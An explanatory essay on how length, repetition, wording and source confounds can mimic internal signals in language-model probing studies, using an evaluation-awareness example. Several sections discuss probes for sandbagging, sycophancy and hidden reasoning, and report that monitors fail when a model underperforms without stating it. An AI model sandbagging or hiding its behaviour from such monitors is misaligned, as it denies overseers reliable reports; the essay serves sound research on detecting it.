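# Controlling for length, repetition and surface form when claiming an internal signal in a language model

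## What does it mean to find an internal signal, and what else could explain it?

A language model computes a very large number of intermediate values as it processes a prompt. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have searched these values for traces of particular properties, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a statement is true, or whether the model is about to refuse a request. An internal signal is a pattern in these values that someone claims represents one such property. The usual evidence is that the values differ between a set of prompts with the property and a set without it. But the two sets nearly always differ in other ways too, and any of those differences could produce the result by itself.

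Suppose a researcher collects 100 exam-style prompts (instructions, a question, usually some lettered answers) and 100 messages that people sent to a chat service. The model's internal values separate the two groups almost perfectly, and the researcher claims to have found a "being tested" signal. Real studies use this design because a model that recognises a test might behave differently than in ordinary use. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) found that the scores in these studies depend heavily on how the experimenter words the prompts.

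### From a prompt to one vector

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an embedding table turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that each block adds its output to the existing vector, so the vector at any depth is the token's original embedding plus the outputs of all the blocks so far.

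An activation is this vector at one layer and one token position. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-14B, an open model with 40 layers whose activations each hold 5,120 numbers. A prompt of 190 tokens gives 190 activations at every layer.

Most analyses use one vector per prompt, so the researcher has to choose how to get it from the activations at each token. A last-token reading takes the activation at the final token, the only position that can attend to the whole prompt. A mean-pooled reading averages the activations over all tokens, which, as *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) points out, dilutes anything that is active in only a few of them. This choice matters a good deal for which confounds can affect the result.

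### Directions, probes and AUROC

With one vector per prompt, the simplest analysis is to average the 100 exam vectors, average the 100 chat vectors, and subtract the chat average from the exam average. The difference is a direction in activation space. To score a new prompt, the researcher projects its activation onto that direction by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products. A high score means the prompt's activation is more like those of the exam prompts.

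A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that learns to predict the label from the activation. Like the difference of means, a linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, but generally with different weights. The difference of means ignores how widely prompts of the same kind scatter, whereas a good classifier puts less weight on directions along which they scatter a lot. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, built a continuous family of directions between these two extremes and found that the best detector was not the plain difference of means. Both methods can pick up confounds, and a trained probe is if anything more exposed, because it learns to use whatever separates the labels.

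The standard measure is the AUROC, the fraction of pairs in which the exam prompt scores higher than the chat message. Pairing every exam prompt with every chat message makes 10,000 pairs, so if the exam prompt scores higher in 9,700 of them, the AUROC is 0.97. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) computes the AUROC within each problem, comparing passing with failing attempts, so that differences in difficulty between problems cannot explain the ranking. The AUROC can change noticeably with the tokens used for the reading. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), a difference-of-means detector had an average AUROC of 0.952 at the last token and 0.853 when the reading was averaged over all tokens.

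An AUROC of 0.97 establishes that something separates the two sets. It carries no information about what that something is.

### What a difference of means adds up to

The problem is easier to see if we assume that concepts enter activations linearly, so that an activation is a sum of vectors, one per concept, each multiplied by how strongly that concept is present. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) uses this assumption to analyse pairs of texts. Its example compares "pretty pink round matte frame" with "ugly grey round metallic frame". The judgement, colour and texture change, while the shape and object stay the same. Under the linear assumption, the difference between the two activations is the sum of the three shifts, because the unchanged concepts cancel.

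The same arithmetic holds for averages. Write $v_t$ for the vector of the target property and $v_k$ for the vector of confound $k$. Then

$$\Delta\mu = (\bar t_{exam}-\bar t_{chat})\,v_t \;+\; \sum_k (\bar c_{k,exam}-\bar c_{k,chat})\,v_k$$

where $\bar t$ and $\bar c_k$ are the average amounts of the target and of confound $k$ in each prompt set. In words: the difference between the means equals the target's contribution plus, for every confound, the gap in that confound times its own vector. Random variation between prompts also contributes, but it shrinks as the sets grow. The confound terms do not shrink. Ten thousand prompts of each kind would give a more precise estimate of the same mixture.

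Suppose activations have just two entries and the model has no representation of being tested, so $v_t$ is zero. The exam prompts average 190 tokens and the chat messages average 40. Lettered options appear in 80% of the exam prompts and in none of the chat messages.

| Property | Exam average | Chat average | Gap | Vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being tested | 1 | 0 | 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
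| Length, in hundreds of tokens | 1.9 | 0.4 | 1.5 | (2, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Lettered options | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | (0, 5) | (0, 4) |
| Total | | | | | (3, 4) |

The two means are 5 units apart, and none of that distance comes from the target. Scaled to length one, the direction is (0.6, 0.8), so a prompt scores 1.2 points per hundred tokens, plus 4 if it has lettered options. If every exam prompt is longer than every chat message, the AUROC in this toy example is exactly 1. Yet a 190-token takeaway menu with lettered dishes scores 6.28, above the exam prompts' average of 5.48. A 40-token exam question without options scores 0.48, the same as the average chat message.

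Confounds can hide a real signal as well as produce a false one. If being tested had contributed (0, −4), it would have cancelled the layout term, and the researcher would have seen a smaller difference than with no target signal.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, deliberately produced this kind of contamination in a real model. They took ten concepts, sorted the example texts into five topic groups, and built two training sets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic. They computed each concept's direction by subtracting the average of all the class means from the concept's own mean, much like the simple subtraction above. With the skewed set, the cosine between that direction and the topic's own direction reached 0.849, where 1 means the same direction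 and 0 means a right angle. Steering (adding the vector to the activations while the model runs) scored 0.565 with the natural mix and 0.306 with the skewed set, and subtracting the topic component brought the score back to 0.583. This repair required knowing what had contaminated the direction, which the researcher with the exam prompts does not know.

In the equation, many combinations of terms add up to the same measured vector $\Delta\mu$, so examining that vector more closely will not show which terms produced it. To separate two concepts, the method of Joshi and colleagues requires data in which one varies while the other stays fixed. If every exam prompt has lettered options and no chat message does, the data contain no such case. This problem is called aliasing. The two explanations vary together perfectly, so no analysis of those prompts alone can tell them apart.

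The linear assumption is a useful simplification, but real activations need not fit it exactly. The effect of length may depend on layout, for instance. Even where the assumption holds, concept vectors need not be at right angles. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which three independent concepts share two dimensions and at least some of their vectors must overlap. So even a researcher who had the true "being tested" vector could find that long prompts score high on it because the length vector points partly in the same direction.

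### How the confounds get into activations

Length can affect an internal signal in several ways, the most obvious of which involve token position. Under causal attention, each token attends to itself and everything before it, so attention weights are divided among 10 tokens at position 10 and among 190 at position 190. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, traced part of the positional information in attention patterns to this normalisation and the rest to activations that vary with position. The effect was strongest in the first five tokens, dropped about fourfold over the next seven, halved again before the 25th, and stayed small after that. Through this route alone, last-token readings at positions 40 and 190 might differ very little. Mean-pooled readings could differ more, because the first 25 tokens make up 62.5%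 of a 40-token prompt but only 13% of a 190-token one.

Averaging over tokens creates another length effect because a few tokens, typically the first one and some delimiters, have a handful of entries with values that can be several orders of magnitude above normal. Sun and colleagues call these values massive activations. If the first token has a value of 1,000 in one entry, it adds 25 to that entry's mean in a 40-token prompt and about 5 in a 190-token prompt, regardless of what the prompts are about. Noël drops the start-of-text token before averaging, which removes the most predictable part of this effect.

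The length of the expected output can also be a confound. *How Much is Left?* (2026) reports that models linearly encode how many tokens of output remain. An exam question may call for a single letter and a chat message for three paragraphs, so a direction that seems to encode "being tested" could partly encode that the answer will be short.

Repetition matters because attention at a later copy of a word can draw on the earlier copies, which changes what the block adds at that position. Exam prompts repeat "question", "option" and "answer" many times, which most chat messages do not. Repetition also has a cruder effect on a mean-pooled reading, because a word that occurs six times enters the average six times.

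Vocabulary affects activations through the embeddings, which remain a term in the sum at every later layer. This is a particular problem for last-token readings. If the exam prompts end in "Answer:" and the chat messages end in a question mark, the researcher is comparing the activations of different tokens, even before context has any effect. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) describes an audit of rewritten prompts to remove such "Answer:" fields. Topic has the same effect on a larger scale because it changes many words at once.

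Layout is also made of tokens. Line breaks, option letters and the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's each have an embedding, and later tokens attend to them. A line break may also be one of the delimiters that carry a massive activation. Two prompts that a person would read as the same question can therefore differ at many token positions.

The source corpus is the worst of these confounds because it combines all the others with differences nobody thought to measure, such as spelling, editing, period, author and audience. Sahoo and colleagues used deductive, inductive and abductive questions, taking each type from a different benchmark. A probe for the type of reasoning reached 100% accuracy. A probe for the source benchmark had to do equally well, and did, because the two labels coincided for every question. The exam researcher has the same problem if all the exam prompts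 came from one collection and all the chat messages from another.

### Four claims that sound alike

"The model has a being-tested signal" can mean several things, and they are not equally hard to establish.

The weakest claim is that a probe can decode the label, which here means telling exam prompts from chat messages among prompts that weren't used to fit it. This claim needs fresh test prompts and a null floor, which is the score the same analysis reaches when the labels or the direction carry no relevant information. One way to get a floor is to use control tasks, which randomise the labels. The floor can be surprisingly high. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) asks whether a hypothetical probe score of 87.8 is high or low, and cites studies in which probes decoded a good deal even from a randomised version of the model. In the exam example, the label is almost certainly decodable,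 but this is not very interesting because anyone can tell the two sets of prompts apart by looking at them.

Specificity also requires that the separation come from the fact that the model is being tested, not from features that accompany testing. To show this, the researcher needs matched controls, which are prompts that lack the property but share the confounds, such as the takeaway menu with lettered dishes. In the equation, a good match sets a confound's gap to zero, so its vector drops out whatever its value. A text-only baseline predicts the label from the words or from simple counts, without activations, and shows how much of the separation the text alone could explain. Residualization estimates the confounds' contribution from measured values and subtracts it. This works only for confounds that the researcher has measured and that are not aliased with the label.

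A signal that is specific within one design may still fail elsewhere, so claiming that it holds across prompts requires testing it on entirely new prompt sets, with different templates, framings and sources. A random split of the 200 prompts is not enough, because the test half shares its template with the training half. Transfer to a new set is also weak evidence if that set closely resembles the training set. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trained probes on each of 40 grammar datasets and tested them on the others. Accuracy was higher when the two datasets were more similar in sentence length and shared words, although this similarity did not fully explain the probes' success.

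The strongest claim is that the model uses the signal. To test it, the researcher has to add or remove the direction and see what changes in the output. Decoding the signal is not enough. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a street map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink available at the printing works as well as about the streets, though nobody uses the ink to navigate. Yetman argues that an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. A probe score is direct evidence only for the first of these conditions.

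Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. Accurately predicting refusal from a layer supports the claim that refusal is decodable there. An intervention supports the claim that changing the activations there changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that this is *the* refusal mechanism. Removing a property along one direction may leave it readable along others, so *Refit the Probe* (2026) recommends fitting a new probe to the altered activations before drawing any conclusion from the output. The best direction for probing may also not be the best one to intervene on. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, Sadeghi and Becker found that the best direction for steering was either the difference of means or closer to it than the best direction for probing was.

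Evidence of use does not settle the weaker claims. Suppose that lettered options make the model answer with a single letter. Adding the (3, 4) direction from the table to a chat message might then produce a curt, exam-like reply. The researcher would have found a real causal effect, but from a direction that has nothing to do with being tested.

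## How much of the result can be predicted from the text alone?

The researcher with the exam prompts can start with a text-only baseline, which is quick to run. If a program that counts words separates exam prompts from chat messages as well as the probe does, the probe's AUROC of 0.97 is not evidence of anything beyond those words.

A model computes its activations from the text, so they can't contain more information about the label than the text does. But information can be present and still be hard to extract. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an encrypted document, which carries as much information about its topic as the readable version. A text-only baseline therefore compares the probe with a deliberately limited predictor that uses only the text, and the outcome of the comparison depends on how limited that predictor is.

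### From character counts to everything in the output

The crudest baseline is length. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), which concerns probes for unsafe prompts, includes a baseline that uses the number of characters as the score, without any fitting. Length can also serve as a crude detector of hallucinations. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) used three length features to predict which answers to grade-school maths problems were correct, with an AUROC of 0.687.

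A bag-of-words baseline counts how often each word occurs and ignores word order. The usual version, TF-IDF, multiplies each count by a factor that is larger for rarer words. One common formula is $\ln(N/n)$, where $N$ is the number of prompts and $n$ is the number that contain the word. If "option" occurs in 80 of the researcher's 200 prompts and "the" in 190, the factors are 0.92 and 0.05. A prompt that uses "option" four times and "the" ten times then scores 3.7 for "option" and 0.5 for "the". A logistic regression learns one weight per word so that the weighted sum predicts the label. This is the same kind of classifier as a linear probe, but with word counts instead of activations. Adding word pairs and short character sequences lets the baseline pick up some phrasing, word endings and numbers.

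Training the usual probe on the token embeddings alone gives a similar baseline from inside the model. With mean pooling, this is almost a bag of words, because the average embedding depends only on which tokens occur and in what proportions. If the probe reads only the last position, the baseline contains only the final token, so it can score poorly and seem to rule out a text-based explanation even when the full text predicts the result.

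*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports scores for a probe that sorts texts into ten emotions. Chance is 10%, and a probe trained on shuffled labels got 10.6%. The embedding layer got 54.5%, and TF-IDF, which uses weighted word counts, got 54.6%. The best probe, at layer 11, got 63.6%, which is 54 points above chance but only 9 points above TF-IDF. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of model-internal information only to the extent that it beats the strongest baseline.

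Outperforming a bag of words is still a fairly easy test. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an AUROC for sentiment of 0.97 from activations and 0.83 from TF-IDF, which scores lower because word counts handle negation and sarcasm badly. But a reader can tell from the text that "not bad" is praise, so the gap shows only that activations hold more information than word counts, not that they hold more than a good reader could find in the text.

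On synthetic logic puzzles, Kirin found that a fine-tuned language model that read the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning could predict whether the eventual answer would be correct about as well as a probe on the same tokens. The probe had an AUROC of 0.758, while the token probabilities gave only 0.515, so comparing the probe with token probabilities alone would have made the internal signal look large.

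### Scoring texts the classifier has not trained on

With 5,120 numbers per activation and only 200 prompts, a linear probe can nearly always fit its training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. A word classifier with thousands of words has the same problem, so both need out-of-fold scores. The researcher divides the prompts into five folds of 40, trains on four, scores the fifth, and repeats until every prompt has a score from a classifier that did not train on it. The vocabulary, the rarity factors, the choice of layer and anything else that depends on the data also have to come from the training folds. The probe and the baseline should use the same folds.

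This procedure is unreliable if near-duplicates are split between the training and test data. Suppose the 100 exam prompts are really ten questions in ten wordings each. After a random split, about seven of the other nine wordings of any held-out prompt will be in the training data. A classifier can then do well by recognising the question about photosynthesis, without learning anything general about exams. This may inflate the scores of the probe and the baseline by different amounts, which makes the gap between them unreliable too. Kirin describes making this mistake in earlier work on the same model, where each source item produced several rows and a random split put rows from the same item in both training and test data. The remedy is to assign folds by question, template or source item, whichever is the largest unit that the texts share.

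### What do the activations add?

Simply subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's can miss a real contribution. Hewitt and colleagues imagine a representation that encodes a word's part of speech only when the word itself doesn't settle it. Such words are relatively rare, so the representation would score worse than a plain word list, even though it holds exactly what the list lacks. Their solution, conditional probing, is to train one classifier on the baseline and another on the baseline and the representation together. In terms of AUROC, the incremental value is

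$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUROC}(\text{baseline}+\text{activations})-\mathrm{AUROC}(\text{baseline})$$

In RoBERTa, an older language model, the method showed that part-of-speech information missing from the embeddings remained accessible in much deeper layers than the ordinary comparison had suggested.

Li, Ma and Wang (2026) measured incremental value against an unusually full baseline in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*. They gave cybersecurity questions to two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the open-ended task, the model reads a description of an attack technique or software weakness and writes its identifier from a public catalogue (ATT&CK or CWE). A response counts as an error only if it contains an identifier that doesn't exist, so a wrong but real identifier isn't counted. In the multiple-choice task, which uses the CyberMetric dataset, the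 model picks one of four answers. They collected roughly 8,700 open-ended responses and 1,750 multiple-choice responses from each model.

The baseline had five blocks of features:

- the answer itself, meaning the identifiers or the chosen letter
- surface features such as length and format
- the text of the response or of the selected option
- token probabilities and agreement among repeated samples
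- the prompt

Li and colleagues used a logistic regression to score each block and another to combine the scores. They then measured the gain from adding a probe's score as another input to the combining classifier. The probe used activations from a layer they had fixed in advance at 70% of the model's depth. They kept all six responses to an open-ended prompt in the same fold.

| Model and task | Baseline | Activations alone | Both | Gain |
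|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, open-ended | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Llama, open-ended | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8221 | 0.8292 | 0.8498 | 0.0277 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7689 | 0.7916 | 0.8075 | 0.0387 |

In the multiple-choice rows, the baseline includes both the selected option and the full response. The paper's headline gains are for Llama, about 0.004 (95% interval 0.0014 to 0.0075) and 0.039 (0.026 to 0.052), and both intervals exclude zero.

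For Qwen, a classifier that used only the identifiers in the response reached an AUROC of 0.9826, compared with 0.94 from activations. The classifier scored this high because the label is defined by whether an identifier exists, and it may have memorised which identifiers are fake. Li and colleagues planned to test this by keeping every identifier within a single fold, but when they linked records that shared a prompt or an identifier, 99.2% of the records ended up in one group. It is still unknown how well the activations or the baseline would work on unfamiliar identifiers.

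The tenfold difference between Llama's two gains is also partly due to the baselines, since a baseline of 0.9712 leaves at most 0.0288 to gain. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) defines headroom as the gap between what simple inputs predict and what the full input could predict, and recommends reporting the share of it that the probe recovers. If we take 1 as the ceiling, the activations recover between 14% and 17% of the headroom in all four rows. These shares are rough because a perfect score may be out of reach, but they give no sign that activations are much more useful in multiple choice.

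The gain depends at least as much on what the baseline includes. Llama's multiple-choice gain was 0.0596 until Li and colleagues added the full response (median length 886 characters) to the baseline. When they removed token probabilities and sample agreement, Qwen's multiple-choice baseline fell to 0.568 and the gain rose to 0.257, although the activations were the same.

The text alone barely predicts Qwen's errors, so wording is a poor explanation for the activations' score of 0.829 on the multiple-choice questions. The activations mostly overlap with the model's own confidence, since token probabilities and agreement scored 0.826 without them. Token probabilities are part of the model's output, but they aren't surface form, because the model computes them from its final activations. A baseline that includes all the other predictors is the right one for deciding whether activations are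 worth collecting. To test for a confound in the wording, the researcher also needs a text-only baseline.

### Published claims beside a text-only baseline

Garg tested how much a classifier could learn from simple features of the input text in four well-known probing studies. These features predicted some results about as well as the probes did, but not others. One study had reported probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chat model's activations with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. Classifiers using word and character counts from the conversations reached 0.92 to 0.98. Another study had found that activations encode the locations of named places. For New York City, the spelling of the names gave an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of 0.33, compared with 0.22 and 0.36 for probes on a smaller and a larger model. For places around the world, spelling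 gave 0.61 and the probes gave 0.88 and 0.91, so in that case the activations held considerably more information about location than the spelling did.

The claim that models encode whether a statement is true held up best against text-only prediction, though not on every dataset. For statements about which of two numbers is larger, the text alone predicted the label with 0.97 to 0.99 accuracy, so a probe trained and tested on those statements provides little extra evidence. But a text classifier trained on the number statements dropped to 0.49 on statements about Spanish–English translations because its word cues didn't transfer, while the direction found by the published probes still worked, with 0.97 accuracy.

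Sycophancy, meaning flattery or agreement at the expense of accuracy, looks closer to the user-attribute case. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), TF-IDF came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUC of the activation probe on Gemma's responses and within 0.03 to 0.08 on Llama's. The paper attributes the remaining gap to information that the text doesn't contain. Kirin's fine-tuned reader is a reason to doubt this explanation, because a better text classifier might close the gap. Datasets for evaluation awareness have the same weakness, and a bag-of-words classifier scored 0.993 on one.

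Hallucination benchmarks can leak the label more directly. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, found that four of six benchmarks put both the correct and the hallucinated answer into the prompt. On one of these, HaluEval, a simple measure of word overlap between the two answers had an AUROC of 0.98. On HaluBench, where models had answered freely, the overlap measure was at chance and two supervised probes reached about 0.91. This is decent evidence for the probes, but the text baseline was a single fixed similarity score. A classifier trained on the wording of the responses could have done better than chance, and would be a more convincing baseline.

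### Does the probe use the same cues?

If word counts predict the label as well as the probe does, the dataset can't isolate the signal. The probe might be reading the claimed property or only counting words, and a second score on the same texts can't distinguish these cases. Garg draws this conclusion about user attributes. The conversations in that study were role-plays written to reveal the attribute, so high accuracy can neither establish nor rule out that the model represents it.

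Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested a similar inference about whole models. In natural language inference, a model decides whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Models that saw only one of the two sentences were 70% accurate on a standard dataset, compared with 91% for models that saw both, so critics suspected that full models were ignoring the premise too. Srikanth and Rudinger took examples that a partial-input or bag-of-words model got right and edited only the premise, by hand, so that the correct label changed. A hypothesis-only model would give the same answer as before, which is now wrong. The full model was right on 76% to 90% of the edited examples for five of the six kinds of label change and on 42% for the sixth (from neutral to implied), so it was using the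 premise, though imperfectly. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and found that some models do rely on such shortcuts, depending on the task and the data.

Probes can be tested the same way, by changing the cue while keeping the property and measuring how the score changes. In *The Illusion of Intent* (ICML 2026), removing the most predictive words lowered the AUROC of probes for malicious intent from 1.0 to below 0.10, so the probes clearly depended on those words. A probe with no information left would score about 0.5. A score below 0.10 means that the probe ranks the benign prompt above the malicious one in more than 90% of pairs, so something still separates the two groups, but in the wrong direction.

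### Removing the text that reveals the behaviour

Another ICML 2026 paper, *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, examined probes for sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The text often reveals these behaviours, for example when a system prompt instructs the model to underperform or when the model describes what it is doing in its reasoning. Filtering out such passages lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

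Filtering the text can also remove evidence of a genuine signal. If a model writes "I'll get this one wrong on purpose", deleting the sentence also deletes the activations at those tokens, where the signal might well be strongest. The paper's second experiment avoids this by using model organisms, which are models trained to show a particular behaviour so that researchers can study it. These were trained to show the behaviour without ever stating it. On these models, the probes scored 0.58 for bias and 0.51, almost exactly chance, for sandbagging.

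The paper compares these scores with 0.74 and 0.89 from the unfiltered evaluations. The models changed as well, and the extra training could have altered how they represent the behaviour, so the drop from 0.89 to 0.51 doesn't isolate the effect of deleting text from one set of transcripts. Together, the two experiments make a strong case that much of the original performance depended on the behaviour being stated. These probes failed to find an internal trace of silent sandbagging, but the experiments don't show that none exists.

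### Is a probe useful even if it reads visible text?

Someone who runs a monitoring system can reasonably use a probe that improves prediction without caring where the improvement comes from. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained probes on synthetic conversations to flag high-stakes ones, and the probes clearly beat a TF-IDF classifier on separate evaluation datasets. Many combinations of a probe with another detector also did better than either alone.

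However, a probe that relies on text cues is useful only when those cues are present. A sandbagging monitor matters most when the model doesn't announce what it is doing, and in that condition the probes above fell to 0.51. Good prediction also doesn't support the claim of a specific signal, since the exam researcher's probe could predict well just by detecting lettered options.

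## Does the length of the text explain the difference?

The exam prompts average 190 tokens and the chat messages average 40, so token count alone might separate them about as well as the researcher's probe does. A length baseline would test this, but it can't show whether the probe depends on length. To find that out, the researcher has to test the probe on exam prompts and chat messages of the same length, or estimate how well it would separate them.

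### How length enters a measurement

When a signal is read at the last token, the length of the prompt determines that token's position. GPT-2 adds a different learned vector to the embedding at each position, so position changes the activation directly. In models without such vectors, the effect may be small, since the positional effects that Ruscio and colleagues measured mostly faded after the first 25 tokens.

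Summing the activations over all tokens makes text length much easier to decode. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) explain why length is decodable even from an untrained GPT-2. A nonlinear step in the first layer turns inputs centred on zero into outputs with a positive average, which gives every token's vector a small constant component. The sum includes this component once per token, so its total grows in proportion to the length of the text.

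Averaging stops this accumulation, but length still affects how much the averages vary, because random differences between tokens cancel more completely in a longer text. If these differences were independent, the variance of the average would be proportional to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of tokens. The variance would then be almost five times as large for a 40-token chat message as for a 190-token exam prompt, even if both kinds of prompt drew their tokens from the same distribution.

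Some studies use the whole matrix of activations, with one row per token. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, looks for signs of deception in a quantity called residual rank:

$$RR = 1-\frac{\sigma_1+\dots+\sigma_8}{\sum_i \sigma_i}$$

The singular values $\sigma_i$ measure how far the token vectors extend along successive perpendicular directions, from largest to smallest. Residual rank is high when much of the total lies outside the top eight directions. A prompt with $N$ tokens has at most $N$ nonzero singular values, so a prompt of eight tokens or fewer has a residual rank of zero. If all $N$ singular values were equal, residual rank would be $1-8/N$, or 0.80 at 40 tokens and 0.96 at 190. Real singular values are very unequal, and Nyoma's average residual ranks are all below 0.4, but adding varied text will still tend to raise residual rank.

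### Four ways to hold length fixed

Histogram matching discards prompts until the two sets have the same distribution of lengths. The researcher sorts the prompts into bins, perhaps 20 tokens wide, and keeps equal numbers of exam prompts and chat messages in each. This requires no assumption about how length affects activations. But if the longest chat message has 90 tokens and the shortest exam prompt has 100, no prompts remain. Even with some overlap, the researcher compares unusually short exam prompts with unusually long chat messages, and the result may not hold for typical ones.

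Controlling for length can greatly reduce performance. *PsychoPass* (2026) detects adversarial conversations from geometric features, and its best AUROC on data with equalised lengths was about 0.70. The paper models length and the shape of the conversation as independent signals that separate the two classes by 3.27 and 0.74 standard deviations, respectively. Together they separate the classes by 3.35 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.99. Almost all of that performance came from length, though the shape signal was still above chance.

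Padding keeps every prompt and adds neutral text to the shorter ones, but the filler becomes a new difference between the sets. An average chat message would need 150 tokens of filler, which would then make up 79% of the tokens averaged in a mean-pooled reading. A last-token reading is less affected if the filler comes first, but the last token can still attend to it.

Analysis within length bands also keeps every prompt, but computes the result separately for short, medium and long ones, which can quickly leave too few prompts in each band. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) divided 50 maths problems into thirds by output length for each of two models and recomputed its score for hidden reasoning. The score was positive in all six bands and statistically significant in five. In the sixth it was 0.465 with a p-value of 0.23, which is hard to interpret with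 only 17 problems. These bands also don't allow a comparison of the two models at equal length, because outputs averaged 425 tokens in one model's longest band and 683 in the other's shortest. Length also still varies within wide bands.

To control for length by regression, a researcher fits a line that predicts the score, or each entry of the activation, from the token count or its logarithm, and then analyses only the residuals. This uses all the data, but it works only if the fitted curve matches how the score or activation changes with length. If the sets don't overlap in length, the regression has to extrapolate, and a line fitted to both sets together may also remove part of a real difference between them.

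Regressing out length has affected published signals to very different degrees. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) predicts whether a program will pass its tests from the model's activations before it writes the program. Removing the linear effect of prompt length from every entry of the activation lowered the AUROC from 0.881 to 0.842. A nonlinear effect could remain, but length alone scored only 0.657, and nonlinear models of length also scored well below 0.842. Length is therefore a poor explanation for most of this signal.

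*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that the number of hedging words, such as "maybe" and "wait", predicted with an AUROC of 0.807 whether Qwen3-8B had solved a maths problem. Regressing out output length lowered the AUROC to 0.474, so the hedge count was apparently a proxy for length.

*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) scores each answer with a log-likelihood ratio summed over tokens, so longer answers tend to get more extreme scores. Regressing out length changed the AUROC for single answers by at most 0.01, except in one comparison between an owl-loving model and an unprompted one, where it fell from 0.88 to 0.81. The paper still uses the raw ratio for its main results, reasoning that any help from length is legitimate because the method has no information about which model writes longer answers.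 That is reasonable for a detector, but the drop matters for understanding what the detector responds to.

If length is given to the probe as one more input, the activations can leave it with almost no influence. Kirin combined 24,576 activation values with a handful of surface features, including prompt length. On the first 170 questions, the surface features received 0.011% of the weight, and the combined probe scored the same as one with activations alone. This could easily be mistaken for evidence that length adds nothing, but the activations had swamped the few surface features. To fix this, Kirin compressed the activations before adding the surface features.

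### A correlation that exists only between bands

Suppose the researcher asks people to rate how much each of eight prompts looks like a test, and compares the ratings with the prompts' scores on the "being tested" direction. Four prompts have about 40 tokens and four have about 190.

| Band | Direction score and rating of each prompt | Averages | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | (1, 1), (1, 3), (3, 1), (3, 3) | (2, 2) | 0 |
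| Long | (5, 5), (5, 7), (7, 5), (7, 7) | (6, 6) | 0 |
| Pooled | all eight | (4, 4) | 0.8 |

Among prompts of similar length, the direction score gives no information about the rating. The pooled correlation is nevertheless 0.8, because long prompts have higher values of both. The law of total covariance separates the two contributions:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)=\mathbb{E}_w[\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y\mid w)]+\mathrm{Cov}_w(\mathbb{E}[X\mid w],\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid w])$$

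Here $w$ is the length band. The first term is the average covariance within bands, which is 0. The second is the covariance of the band averages. These lie 2 below and 2 above the overall average on both variables, so their covariance is 4. Each variable has a total variance of 5 (1 within bands and 4 between them), so the correlation is 4/5.

Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, found the same pattern in a study related to subliminal learning. In subliminal learning, a model picks up another model's preference by training on apparently unrelated data such as lists of numbers. One proposed explanation is that particular animals and numbers are linked in the model's vocabulary. To test for such links, Velmurugan told a model that it loved an animal and measured the log-probability of each number, then told it that it loved the number and measured the log-probability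 of the animal. A positive correlation between the two scores would suggest a link. The test covered 18 animals and all 1,110 strings of one to three digits.

The two Qwen models in the study split these numbers into one token per digit, so a number's score combines several log-probabilities. When Velmurugan averaged them per token, the pooled correlations were +0.097 for the smaller model and +0.233 for the larger. Standardising both scores within each digit count changed the correlations to −0.049 and −0.032. The positive association came entirely from differences between one-, two- and three-digit numbers. Only 110 of the 1,110 strings have fewer than three digits, but they were enough to reverse the sign.

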